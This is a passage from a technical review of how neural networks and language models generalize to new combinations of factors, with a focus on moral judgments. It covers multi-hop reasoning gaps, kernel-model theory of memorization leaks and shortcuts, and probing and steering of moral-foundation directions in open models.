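| Substitutivity: same answer when a synonym replaces a word | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Localism: same answer when the network must work out the parts first | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
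| Overgeneralisation: applying the rule to exceptions | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The substitutivity scores in the table come from the version of the test in which both synonyms were equally common in training. Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the networks for this task, and they warn against using the scores to judge the three designs. But the differences between rows are informative. The Transformer correctly carried out 92% of ordinary commands and only 72% of those with a new pair of operations, though the ordinary commands also required it to recombine parts.

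Held-out combinations of moral factors test systematicity, while changing "she agreed" to "she said yes" would test substitutivity. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

### What became of these failures in language models

Several early failures are now much less severe. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, mention a 2020 result in which a model pretrained on general text matched or beat models designed for SCAN-like tests. COGS, a later test, requires models to produce the logical form of English sentences. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), Transformers originally scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentences and 16–35% on new combinations. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) raised accuracy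 on one hard part of COGS, which involves new sentence structures, from about 2% to above 90% by training on more varied types of phrase. At least some of the early failures were therefore due to a lack of variety in the training data rather than an inability of the networks.

Models also struggled with long calculations. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps didn't fix this.

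Dziri and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call subgraph matching. They broke each calculation into a network of steps and checked which pieces had occurred in training. The pieces of problems that the model got right had occurred much more often, which suggests that it was assembling remembered fragments. The model's written steps are consistent with this. For multiplications of four digits by two, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came from working that contained at least one mistake.

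They also argue that long chains are bound to fail. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, all n steps go right with probability (1 − ε)^n. With a 1% error rate, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. I would not rely on this argument for moral judgment, because a verdict on two or three factors needs few steps. At the same error rate, two steps succeed 98% of the time.

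 The argument also assumes that a model rarely recovers from a mistake, which is less plausible for one that checks its own work.

Yet language models also fail at chains of just two steps. In 2022, Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models could often answer two simple questions but not the question that combined them. A model might correctly answer who wrote a book and when that author was born, and still get the birth year of the book's author wrong. The *compositionality gap* is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those where it gets both simpler questions right. This excludes errors that come from lacking the simpler facts.

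Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models, on tasks such as going from a book to its author's birth year or from a word to the Spanish for its opposite. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the two largest. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. The prompts gave ten worked examples but didn't describe the task, so some errors may come from misjudging the task.

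They also used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they most resemble, to study how a model gets the combined question right. When Llama 3 (3B) translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared partway through. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, the director never visibly appeared. The model seemed to go straight from the film to the year, and its accuracy had little to do with which route it took. A language model could likewise go straight from a familiar kind of story to "wrong" without working out whether anyone consented, and its verdicts on ordinary cases would look the same as if it had.

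More recent models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Small models still often fail. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three models with between one and two billion parameters could recall nearly every fact in 20 two-step chains but completed only 11 or 12 of the chains. They often gave the intermediate answer instead, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), that a model can retrieve the intermediate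 answer and then fail to use it in its later layers.

### Whether a combination is really new

All these scores are hard to interpret for models trained on much of the internet. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together could answer correctly without knowing her birth year. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. This requires guessing what was in the training text, which most companies don't publish.

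The alternative is to control all of the training text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. The training text included single facts about everyone, but it included two-step facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one of two groups of people.

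Models trained without any two-step facts correctly answered 97% of the questions about single facts but only about 1% of the two-step questions. Compounding errors can't explain this gap, since two independent steps at 97% accuracy would both succeed 94% of the time. Adding two-step facts to the training data raised accuracy to as much as 76% on new two-step questions about people in the first group, but accuracy for the second group stayed at 1–2% in every condition. Forgetting was not the cause, because in one condition a Llama-style model correctly answered 99% of the single-fact questions about the second group and still only 1% of the two-step questions.

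Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if it has already seen combined facts about that person. They tested models of up to 774 million parameters and argue, without testing it, that larger ones would fail too. Two other papers suggest that this condition is too strict. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned larger models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a training method that teaches a model to map each intermediate answer to itself. The model can then make some new two-step combinations without having seen any examples of them.

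In a moral story, the relevant facts are usually in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Karmim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did not show the same failure when the prompt supplied the facts. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models can still fail in this setting. Its test gives the birth years of three people, matches each with another person born in the same year, and asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Models with 8 billion parameters got at most about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

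Invented facts work well against contamination when the question is about birthdays. *Think Fast* (2026) goes further and has models chain lookups through tables of fictional names and minerals, so that prior knowledge can't help at any step. Inventing details helps only partly when the test is about moral factors. A researcher can invent the people, the customs and even the kind of intrusion, but not consent, because the test is meant to measure the concept the model already has. The details of an unusual intrusion without consent may be new to the model, but it has read thousands of stories in which something done without consent is wrong. A correct verdict then shows that the model can extend a familiar pairing, as in Loula and colleagues' easy version, but not whether it could have worked out the pairing from its parts.

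### What carries over to moral factors

Researchers can apply the method of the compositionality gap to moral combinations by checking that a model recognises both harm and consent in a story before they blame its wrong verdict on how it combines them. They can also withhold a pairing of moral factors from one kind of story or from all of them, and count how many examples the model needs before its verdicts change.

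Tests of moral composition can't borrow SCAN's fixed rules for correct answers. In SCAN, "twice" changes every verb in the same way, but consent matters for cutting someone and not for looking at them. SCAN does contain one small irregularity. "Jump around right" alternates turns with jumps, but "turn around right" is just four turns. Loula and colleagues found that removing the corresponding "turn" commands from training and testing consistently raised accuracy, and they reported their results without them. A moral dataset can't leave out the exceptions in this way, because they are a large part of what a model has to learn, and people disagree about which exceptions there are.

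Moral factors also come in degrees, unlike the commands in SCAN. A patient may agree under pressure, or after hearing about only some of the risks. If people rate such a case anywhere from 3 to 6 on a seven-point scale, a model that answers 4 has not clearly made a mistake. Exact-match scoring is therefore of little use outside the few combinations on which nearly everyone agrees. For other combinations, researchers need to compare a model's error on new combinations with its error on familiar ones, and compare both with how much people's ratings differ.

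## What training on some combinations implies for the rest

Loula and colleagues' network could use "around right" with a new verb, but it could rarely work out the phrase from its parts. Under Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, these two kinds of gap should have different effects. The theory derives a kernel model's output on a new combination from the combinations in its training data.

### Kernel models

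If K(x, x′) is the similarity between two cases, a kernel model's output is a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to the n training cases:

f(x) = a1·K(x, x1) + a2·K(x, x2) + … + an·K(x, xn)

Training sets the weights a so that the model gives the right output for each training case. The similarity measure is based on a set of features, and the model in effect puts a weight on each one. If several sets of feature weights fit the training data, the usual training method, gradient descent, finds the one with the smallest sum of squares.

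Some neural networks behave approximately like this, including very wide ones and ones that start with large weights. Training hardly changes the features these networks compute and mostly changes how the networks add those features up. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning can also work this way under certain conditions.

A representation is *compositionally structured* if the similarity of two cases depends only on how many factor values they share. An operation with consent is then exactly as similar to an operation without consent as it is to a look with consent, because each pair differs in only one factor. A real model might already represent surgery and dentistry as alike, and could then judge a new dental case by analogy, without combining any factors. The definition rules out this kind of help. An infinitely wide network with random weights preserves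 compositional structure, so adding random layers does not change the kind of rule the model can apply to new cases.

By the main theorem, the output on any case is a sum of amounts, one for each factor value or combination of values that the case shares with at least one training case. The proof splits each similarity into contributions from the shared values and shared combinations, then regroups the sum. The amount for a combination is a constant times the total weight of the training cases that contain it, so it is zero if no training case does. With two factors, the interaction term f12 is therefore zero on an unseen pair, which leaves an additive rule.

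*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies a related problem with yes-or-no inputs. When the training data omits one combination of two inputs, a simpler polynomial can replace the product term that represents their interaction and still fit every training example.

### Predicting the fourth cell

The mole table shows what this means in numbers. With "permissible" again coded as 0 and "wrong" as 1, a kernel model that trains on everything except the cut without consent sees only 0s, so it predicts 0 and gets the cut wrong. Holding out the agreed operation is more informative, because the training data then include a wrong act:

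- x1: look with consent, 0
- x2: look without consent, 0
- x3: cut without consent, 1

Let similarity be the number of shared factor values, plus m if the two cases are identical. Then x1 and x2 have similarity 1, as do x2 and x3, while x1 and x3 have similarity 0. Each case has similarity 2 + m to itself. Writing s for 2 + m, the weights must satisfy:

s·a1 + a2 = 0

a1 + s·a2 + a3 = 0

a2 + s·a3 = 1

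The first equation gives a2 = −s·a1, and the second then gives a3 = (s² − 1)·a1. Substituting both into the third gives a1 = 1/(s(s² − 2)). The agreed operation shares consent with x1, the cut with x3 and nothing with x2, so the prediction is:

f = a1 + a3 = s/(s² − 2)

The correct answer is 0. With m = 0, the model predicts 1, the same as for the cut without consent. It has learned that cutting adds 1 and, from the examples of looking, that consent makes no difference. With m = 1, it predicts 3/7, or about 0.43.

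If the cutoff is 0.5, a score of 3/7 counts as "permissible", which is the right verdict. But the model hasn't learned what consent does. If we swap the codes, so that 1 means "permissible" and 0 means "wrong", and train the same model again, it predicts 1/7, which is below the cutoff and now means "wrong". Raising m pulled the prediction towards 0, which happened to be the code for the correct answer in the first version.

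Now suppose the target is additive, with harm and bad intent each contributing 1. The training cases are harm alone (1), neither (0) and bad intent alone (1). The correct answer for both together is 2. The similarities are the same as before, so only the right-hand sides of the equations change, to 1, 0 and 1. The prediction for both together is 2s/(s² − 2).

| Held-out case | Correct answer | Prediction, m = 0 | Prediction, m = 1 |
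|---|---|---|---|
| Cut with consent | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Harm with bad intent | 2 | 2 | 6/7 |

Going from m = 0 to m = 1 multiplies both predictions by 3/7, which looks like an improvement in the first row but clearly makes things worse in the second.

The three training verdicts in the first row fit "cutting is wrong" as well as they fit "wrong if there is an intrusion and no consent", which is a problem separate from additivity. An additive score with a cutoff can give the right verdict in all four cells, so Lippl and Stachenfeld count "and" rules like the second one as additive tasks. If training included many kinds of intrusion and many ways of agreeing, some of them seen in every combination, an additive model could learn amounts that give the right verdicts on new pairs.

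### Memorization leak

The theorem also shows why the second prediction is too low. With m = 1, the model correctly gives harm without bad intent a score of 1, made up of 3/7 for the harm, 1/7 for the absence of bad intent, and 3/7 for that pair of values. The new case gets 3/7 for harm and 3/7 for bad intent, but nothing for its pair of values, because that pair was not in the training data.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. The model memorizes part of each training answer even though additive amounts alone would have fitted all of them. This happens because training favours weights with a small sum of squares. One weight of 1 has a sum of squares of 1, while two weights of 1/2 have a sum of 1/2, so training spreads the answer over the single factors and the pair.

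They calculate the size of the leak for a task in which two symbols each stand for a number from −4 to 4 and the model has to give the sum. The training data contain every pair in which at least one symbol stands for an "anchor" number. There are p anchors, which average to zero. On new pairs, the model predicts the true sum multiplied by:

p·S / (1 + (p − 2)·S)

Here S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single symbol. S is 1/2 if the representation encodes nothing about pairs, and 1/(2 + m) under the similarity measure above. At S = 0.4, the model predicts 67% of the true sum with one anchor and 86% with three. More varied training therefore reduces the leak. In this theory, it doesn't matter whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of the anchors.

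A model with this fault ranks new moral cases correctly but compresses the differences between their ratings. Researchers will miss the fault if they only check how well the model's ratings correlate with the right ones, so they also need to compare the size of the differences.

The leak also affects the detection of single factors. Suppose a kernel model learns to output 1 for consent and −1 for refusal from surgery stories alone, and a researcher then tests it on trespass. With m = 1, its outputs shrink to 1/2 and −1/2. The signs are still correct, but less noise can reverse them.

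### Shortcut bias

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Suppose the correct label depends only on bad intent, roughly as in Cushman's wrongness ratings. A researcher collects thousands of stories with both bad intent and harm (labelled 1), thousands with neither (labelled −1), and n accidents, which have harm but no bad intent (labelled −1). The researcher trains a model on these stories, then tests it on a failed attempt, which has bad intent but no harm. The training data contain no stories of this kind.

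If each factor adds its amount when present and subtracts it when absent, the amounts for harm and intent must add up to 1 to fit the thousands of common stories. A failed attempt then scores the amount for intent minus the amount for harm, and the correct score is 1. With no accidents in training, the smallest weights that fit make the two amounts equal, so the failed attempt scores 0, which favors neither verdict. With n accidents, and with m now added only when two stories are identical, the failed attempt's score approaches n/(n + m) as the number of common stories grows.

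With one accident and m = 1, the score is 1/2. With one accident and m = 10, it is 1/11, because the model has mostly memorized the accident instead of adjusting its amounts. If m = 10 and harm counts double in the similarity measure, the score falls to −3/17, and the model classifies the failed attempt as permissible. Training accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because the model still classifies every training story correctly, including the accident. Adding a few dozen more accidents to the training set will help, even though adding thousands more of the common stories won't.

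Lippl and Stachenfeld studied shortcuts with a task in which a context cue says which of two features determines the answer. The hardest version left a whole block of feature combinations out of the training data, so the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the missing block, depending on how strongly they represented pairs of values relative to single values. When the missing block was smaller and the cue predicted only 9/16 of the answers, a much wider range of models succeeded.

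### Tests on deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested networks further from the theory's assumptions. They trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision Transformers on pairs of small photographs. In the addition task, each category of image stood for a number.

On new pairs, the networks' answers rose roughly linearly with the true sum but too slowly, as a memorization leak implies. Training on more combinations made the line steeper, as did placing the two images further apart, which led the convolutional networks to represent them more separately. In one exception to the predicted pattern, the leak with four anchors was worse when the new numbers lay outside the anchors' range, which should have made no difference.

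In the context task, all three network designs did better than chance when training left out few combinations and worse than chance when it left out the most. A sum of the form the theorem allows also predicted the networks' outputs on new combinations very well.

The exact sizes did not match the theory's predictions. Training considerably changed the internal similarities in the convolutional networks, whereas a kernel model keeps them fixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 existing models designed to represent features such as shape and position separately. The models' outputs were roughly additive when averaged over many versions of the task, but how strongly the models encoded single features did not predict their errors. So the theory is better evidence about the kind of rule a network will apply to new combinations than about how large its errors will be.

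### A third factor

With three factors, a kernel model can get an interaction right on a new combination if the interacting pair appeared in another setting during training. Suppose the factors are whether someone's skin is broken, whether they consented, and whether the scene is a clinic or a tattoo studio. The training data contain all four combinations for the studio but only three for the clinic, leaving out an operation the patient agreed to. Every pair of values in that held-out case still occurs somewhere in training. The studio stories pair broken skin with consent, an assault in the clinic pairs broken skin with the clinic, and a consensual examination pairs consent with the clinic. Under the theorem, the model can therefore use an amount for "broken skin with consent" that it learned from the tattoo stories.

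Whether training on some combinations generalizes to the rest depends on the representation. The table gives the predictions for three similarity measures, all of which add 1 for each shared value.

| Added to the similarity | Prediction (correct answer 0) | Prediction with codes swapped (correct answer 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each shared pair | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for each shared pair, 1 for a complete match | 0.24 | 0.59 |
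| 1 for a complete match only | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The first model is exactly right. The second has a memorization leak but gives the correct verdict under both codes. The third has no representation of pairs and fails when the codes are swapped. Training on a pair is therefore enough only if the model also represents pairs, which matters when researchers choose which combinations to withhold.

The same pattern appears in Loula and colleagues' results, with "around right" as the pair and the verb as the third factor. The resemblance is only suggestive, since the theory doesn't cover sequences of varying length.

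The method also fails if the model treats different signs of the same thing as separate values. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a version of the context task in which two cues mean the same context, but some features appear in training with only one of them. A kernel model can't extend the rule to the other cue. Similarly, if a model learned about consent to tattoos only from signed forms, and it represents a nod as something unrelated, then "broken skin with a nod" is an unseen pair, and the model can only add the separate effects of the broken skin and the nod. Whether a combination is new thus depends on how the model divides up the factors, which may not be how the researcher does.

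### Building in the rule

Another approach is to restrict the network so that it can combine parts in only one way. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that reconstruct images from a few hidden factors. The decoder, the half of the network that produces the image, makes a separate image for each object and adds these images together. The paper proves that if the true images are also sums of this kind, and some further conditions hold, a network that reconstructs the training images perfectly must recover the separate objects and will also produce new combinations correctly.

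They tested this on images of two balls at different heights. The training data left out every image with both balls in the upper half, leaving three of the four high/low combinations, as in the mole example. The additive network could draw both balls high, but an otherwise similar network that wasn't restricted to be additive couldn't. On the held-out images, the heights the additive network inferred had an average rank correlation of about 0.90 with the true heights, compared with 0.74 for the unrestricted network.

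The restriction also limits what the network can express. An additive decoder can't draw one ball in front of another, because the nearer ball removes part of the farther ball's contribution to the image. Consent removes an objection in much the same way, so an additive decoder would be the wrong design for modeling consent. The proof also requires factors that vary continuously, which excludes yes-or-no factors like those in the mole table. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that separating the factors is not enough, because two decoders can use the same separate factors and produce the same training images, but still produce different images for new combinations.

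*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) allows parts to interact, including by hiding each other, but the correct rule for combining them must be built into the network. The researchers trained two networks, only one of which had the rule built in, to draw pairs of simple shapes. In the training data, one shape varied freely while the other stayed almost fixed. Both networks explained about 95% of the variation in familiar kinds of images. Over all combinations, the network with the built-in rule still explained 95%, while the other did worse than always drawing the average image (an R² of −0.50).

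Even with the correct rule, the training data must show each part clearly enough. If one shape is always partly hidden behind another, no network can learn what the hidden part looks like. A similar problem arises with consent. In the earlier rule f = h × (1 − c), let c be how much of the objection h consent removes. If every operation in training has consent, the data won't show how serious an operation without consent is. The three training cells in the mole example have the opposite gap. They show how serious the cut is, but the only consented act is a look, which nobody objects to even without consent, so a network can't learn c from them.

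Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the combining rule for language is unknown and that a model would have to learn it. For moral factors, people also disagree about the rule, so building one in would mean taking a side. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) proves results for functions that go beyond addition, with interactions up to a fixed order, but someone still has to choose that order.

### Where the theory may not apply

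The kernel theory assumes that the features stay fixed, but many networks learn new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested this on a task where a model learns that A matches B and that B matches C, and then has to infer that A matches C. Kernel models can't do this, because adding up separate facts about two items doesn't determine whether they match.

Fairness can have this structure. Suppose a division is unfair when two people get different shares. Two small shares score 0, and one large and one small share score 1, whoever gets the large one. These are the same training scores as for harm and bad intent, so a kernel model with m = 0 again predicts 2 for the held-out case, two large shares, but the correct score is now 0.

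Networks that started with small weights, and so learned new features, did solve the matching task. They tended to reuse one internal unit for several overlapping pairs, such as A with B and B with C, and that unit then also responded to A with C. In the hardest version of the context task, however, these networks still relied on the shortcut. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization in neural networks in general, and treats the kernel results as a detailed account of one special case.

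Lippl and Stachenfeld left the study of language models for later work. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) have since fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with one to four billion parameters on a task with a general rule and an exception. The models learned which of two sports teams would probably win. In the main version, each of nine teams beat the next one down the list, except that the sixth team also beat the fourth. The models then had to judge new pairings, such as the third team against the seventh.

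The kernel version of the theory predicts that the exception will distort judgments about teams outside the loop it creates, pulling down the teams above the loop and pushing up those below it. The language models broadly followed the predictions. They usually did better than chance on new pairings of teams on the same side of the loop, but their results were inconsistent on pairings across it, and some models were reliably wrong. Stronger regularization, which keeps a model's weights close to their original values during fine-tuning, eventually made a model reliably wrong about the third team and the seventh.

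Consent is in some ways an exception to a rule against cutting people, and self-defence an exception to a rule against hurting them. If moral fine-tuning works like the team task, teaching a model an exception could change its verdicts on similar cases that the exception does not cover. No result here shows this happening with moral cases, and a ranking of teams is much simpler than a body of moral rules. Pretraining has also already shaped a model's verdicts about consent, whereas many of the team names were invented.

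The theory also covers only a single step from a case to an output. A model that reasons in writing can first note that the patient agreed, then assess whether her agreement removes the objection to cutting, and then give a verdict. Each step may be familiar even if the combination of factors is new. The final verdict also need not be additive, even if each step is. Reasoning models had a smaller compositionality gap on Khandelwal and Pavlick's factual questions, but that is only indirect evidence about verdicts on new combinations of moral factors.

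## How language models encode single moral factors

The kernel theory takes a model's features as given, so researchers have to measure whether a language model has a separate feature for each moral factor. Four studies from 2026 come close to measuring this. They look for the moral foundations, or for moral value as a whole, in the activations of open models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

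### Six directions and what they share

For each of the six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one sentence with moral content and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from handwritten examples. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight.

In OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The probes also scored at least 94% at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words of a sentence, so single words may account for much of the success.

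The six probes point in partly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.26 at layer 7. The cosines would be near 1 if the model had a single detector for anything moral, and near 0 if it had six unrelated ones. Individual pairs ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority). The averages were similar in the 7B model and in OLMoE, which uses only some of its parts to process each piece of text.

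One way to picture this is to split each foundation's direction v into a part s that all six share and a part u of its own:

v = √c · s + √(1 − c) · u

If the shared direction s and the six foundation-specific directions u all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two foundations' directions is c. When c = 0.26, each foundation's direction has a shared part of length 0.51 and a specific part of length 0.86. Each direction is therefore mostly specific to its foundation, but all six also have a smaller part in common.

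To test whether the lean is related to morality, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These were as accurate as the moral probes, but their average cosine was only 0.013. This figure depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. When the non-moral concepts all shared one set of 40 neutral statements, it rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral probes.

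The comparison doesn't control for emotional charge. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal tend to be upsetting, and the shared part could represent that. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral partners, but did not run it. Tense and topic are also a poor match for the six foundations because they have little to do with each other, while the foundations are all aspects of morality. Six emotions or six sports would be a closer match, and they might well have a shared part too.

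The pattern forms early in training, as shown by intermediate copies of OLMo-2 1B that Ai2 publishes. At the start, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 steps, the cosine was 0.34 and accuracy was 97%. By step 36,000, the cosine had fallen to 0.29, while accuracy had barely changed. This suggests that the model first learns what moral texts have in common and then gradually represents the different kinds more distinctly.

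The foundations are still far from being the main thing the activations represent. Reblitz-Richardson also used an algorithm to group the 7B model's activations on moral sentences without using the labels. The groups scored at most 0.03 for agreement with the foundations, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

### Whether a direction carries over

A direction for care should be roughly the same whichever sentences about care a researcher uses to find it. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on the 7B model with 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated, five per foundation. The cosine similarity between each foundation's original direction and the one found from the vignettes ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty.

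Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016, so the agreement is probably more than chance, but it is weak. With the same method, directions for different foundations from the original sentences had an average cosine of 0.41. The care direction is therefore more similar to the directions for other foundations in the same data set than to the care direction from another data set. Some of this is noise, since five vignettes give only a rough direction. The figures also compare only matching foundations. Without cosines between different foundations across the two sets, such as care in one and fairness in the other, they can't show whether the sets share a direction for care or only one for morality in general.

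Longer texts caused a different problem. On short narratives, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance at telling moral text from neutral text. Yet all six directions still scored the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs. The directions still worked, but the change of style had shifted all the scores, so the old cutoffs no longer fit. A researcher who trains a consent probe on single sentences and then applies it to stories could easily conclude that the model fails to represent consent in them, when only the cutoff is wrong.

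Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, tried applying directions from one language to another in Llama-3.1. They used pairs of sentences with the same opening and opposite endings. At an animal shelter, for example, the speaker either volunteers to help or ignores the animals. The endings contain words from English and Chinese dictionaries of moral vocabulary.

One probe sorted sentences into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. Its accuracy was 65.6% at the best layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. This task is harder than telling moral from neutral sentences. It also tests a theory of separate factors more directly, because a probe that confuses betrayal with disobedience can still score 100% on the moral-versus-neutral task.

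Hu and colleagues then trained yes-or-no probes in English or Chinese and tested them in the other language. In both directions, probes for sanctity violations transferred well and probes for fairness violations transferred poorly. For other classes, transfer depended on the direction. Chinese-trained probes for care did 28 percentage points better on English than English-trained ones did on Chinese, while for the virtue of sanctity the English-trained probes did 30 points better.

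Hu and colleagues attribute the lopsided results to culture. They argue that the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian idea of *ren*, a broader benevolence that covers the English concept. They may be right, but a shift in the scores could also explain the results. If Chinese text moves all the scores up or down, a probe with a fixed cutoff can transfer between the languages one way but not the other, even if both languages represent care along the same direction. Ranking the sentences within each pair, as Reblitz-Richardson did, would help decide between these explanations.

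### Ordinary writing

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and their instruction-tuned versions. They used GPT-5 mini to expand the psychologists' vignettes to about 200 scenarios for each of five foundations, plus about 200 that break only a social convention. The direction for a foundation is the average activation on its scenarios minus the average on the social-convention scenarios. This contrast is stricter than one with neutral sentences because both sets describe behaviour that people might frown on.

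They tested the directions on Reddit posts that human readers had labelled. In the seven base models, the labelled posts scored slightly higher than non-moral posts for every foundation. A randomly chosen labelled post outscored a randomly chosen non-moral post 61% of the time for authority, the strongest foundation, and 56% of the time for loyalty, the weakest. These are medians across the base models, and chance would be 50%. They come from the best layer for each model and foundation, so if anything they overstate how well the directions work. The directions had scored perfectly on matched sentence pairs, which shows how much tidy test sentences help.

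In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, the directions pointed the wrong way at 33% of layers, with labelled posts scoring below the non-moral ones. In the instruction-tuned version, this happened at only 4% of layers. But instruction tuning weakened the separation of all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that the structure comes from pretraining and that later training reshapes it, which fits how early the structure appeared in OLMo.

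They also call the foundations "highly separable", but their appendix shows that loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, posts about the two are 0.07 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. Loyalty and authority were also the closest pair at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, in a test that used different sentences and a different method, so this overlap is one of the better-supported findings about the foundations.

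Yu and colleagues take the separation of the other foundations as support for pluralist theories of morality over theories based only on harm. This is a stretch, because a model can distinguish a story about incest from one about fraud by subject, and would do so even if people condemned both for the same reason.

### Sparse autoencoders

A direction for care may itself be a mixture of several things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for taking such mixtures apart. It is a small neural network that researchers train on a model's activations, and it rewrites each activation h as a sum of fixed directions d1, d2 and so on, called features:

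h ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + b

The f's are the strengths of the features in this text, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match the activation closely while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The autoencoder that Yu and colleagues used for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B represents each activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, using about 131,000 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to specialise. Ideally, the activation for an operation without consent would contain one feature for cutting, another for missing consent and a few dozen for everything else in the text.

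For each foundation and layer, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features closest in direction to the foundation. To find out what each feature responds to, they searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated it most. GPT-5.1 described what these passages had in common. Human annotators then checked the descriptions that mentioned a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

Some features fit their foundation well. One care feature responds to graphic suffering, and its sample text describes maggots eating a rabbit alive. Others have little to do with morality. One authority feature responds to job titles containing the word "assistant", and one fairness feature responds to the strength of evidence in medical studies. The search found no loyalty features that GPT-5.1 labelled with high confidence, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the small sample of documents.

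The foundations break up into smaller parts, but these are mostly topics. The models may still have features for moral factors, because the search started from the foundation directions and would have found a feature for consent only if it lay close to one of them.

### Steering with the foundations

Yu and colleagues also steered the models and had them fill in a questionnaire about moral concerns. They added or subtracted a foundation's direction, at up to 20% of an activation's usual length, and calculated the average rating from the model's probabilities. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added.

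This is less impressive because, for each combination, the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest response among those that already fitted a straight line. The result therefore shows that such a layer almost always exists, but provides little evidence about the rest of the model. The effects also varied in size. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, care had almost six times the effect of authority. Steering with the ten sparse features instead of the whole direction had a larger effect in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried.

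Steering cost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models they checked. (One of these, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, scored 26% before any steering, where guessing would give 25%, so it had little to lose.)

The main results don't show whether each direction affects only its own foundation, because they include only the change in the matching ratings. They could look the same if the care direction also raised the loyalty ratings or simply made a model prefer higher numbers.

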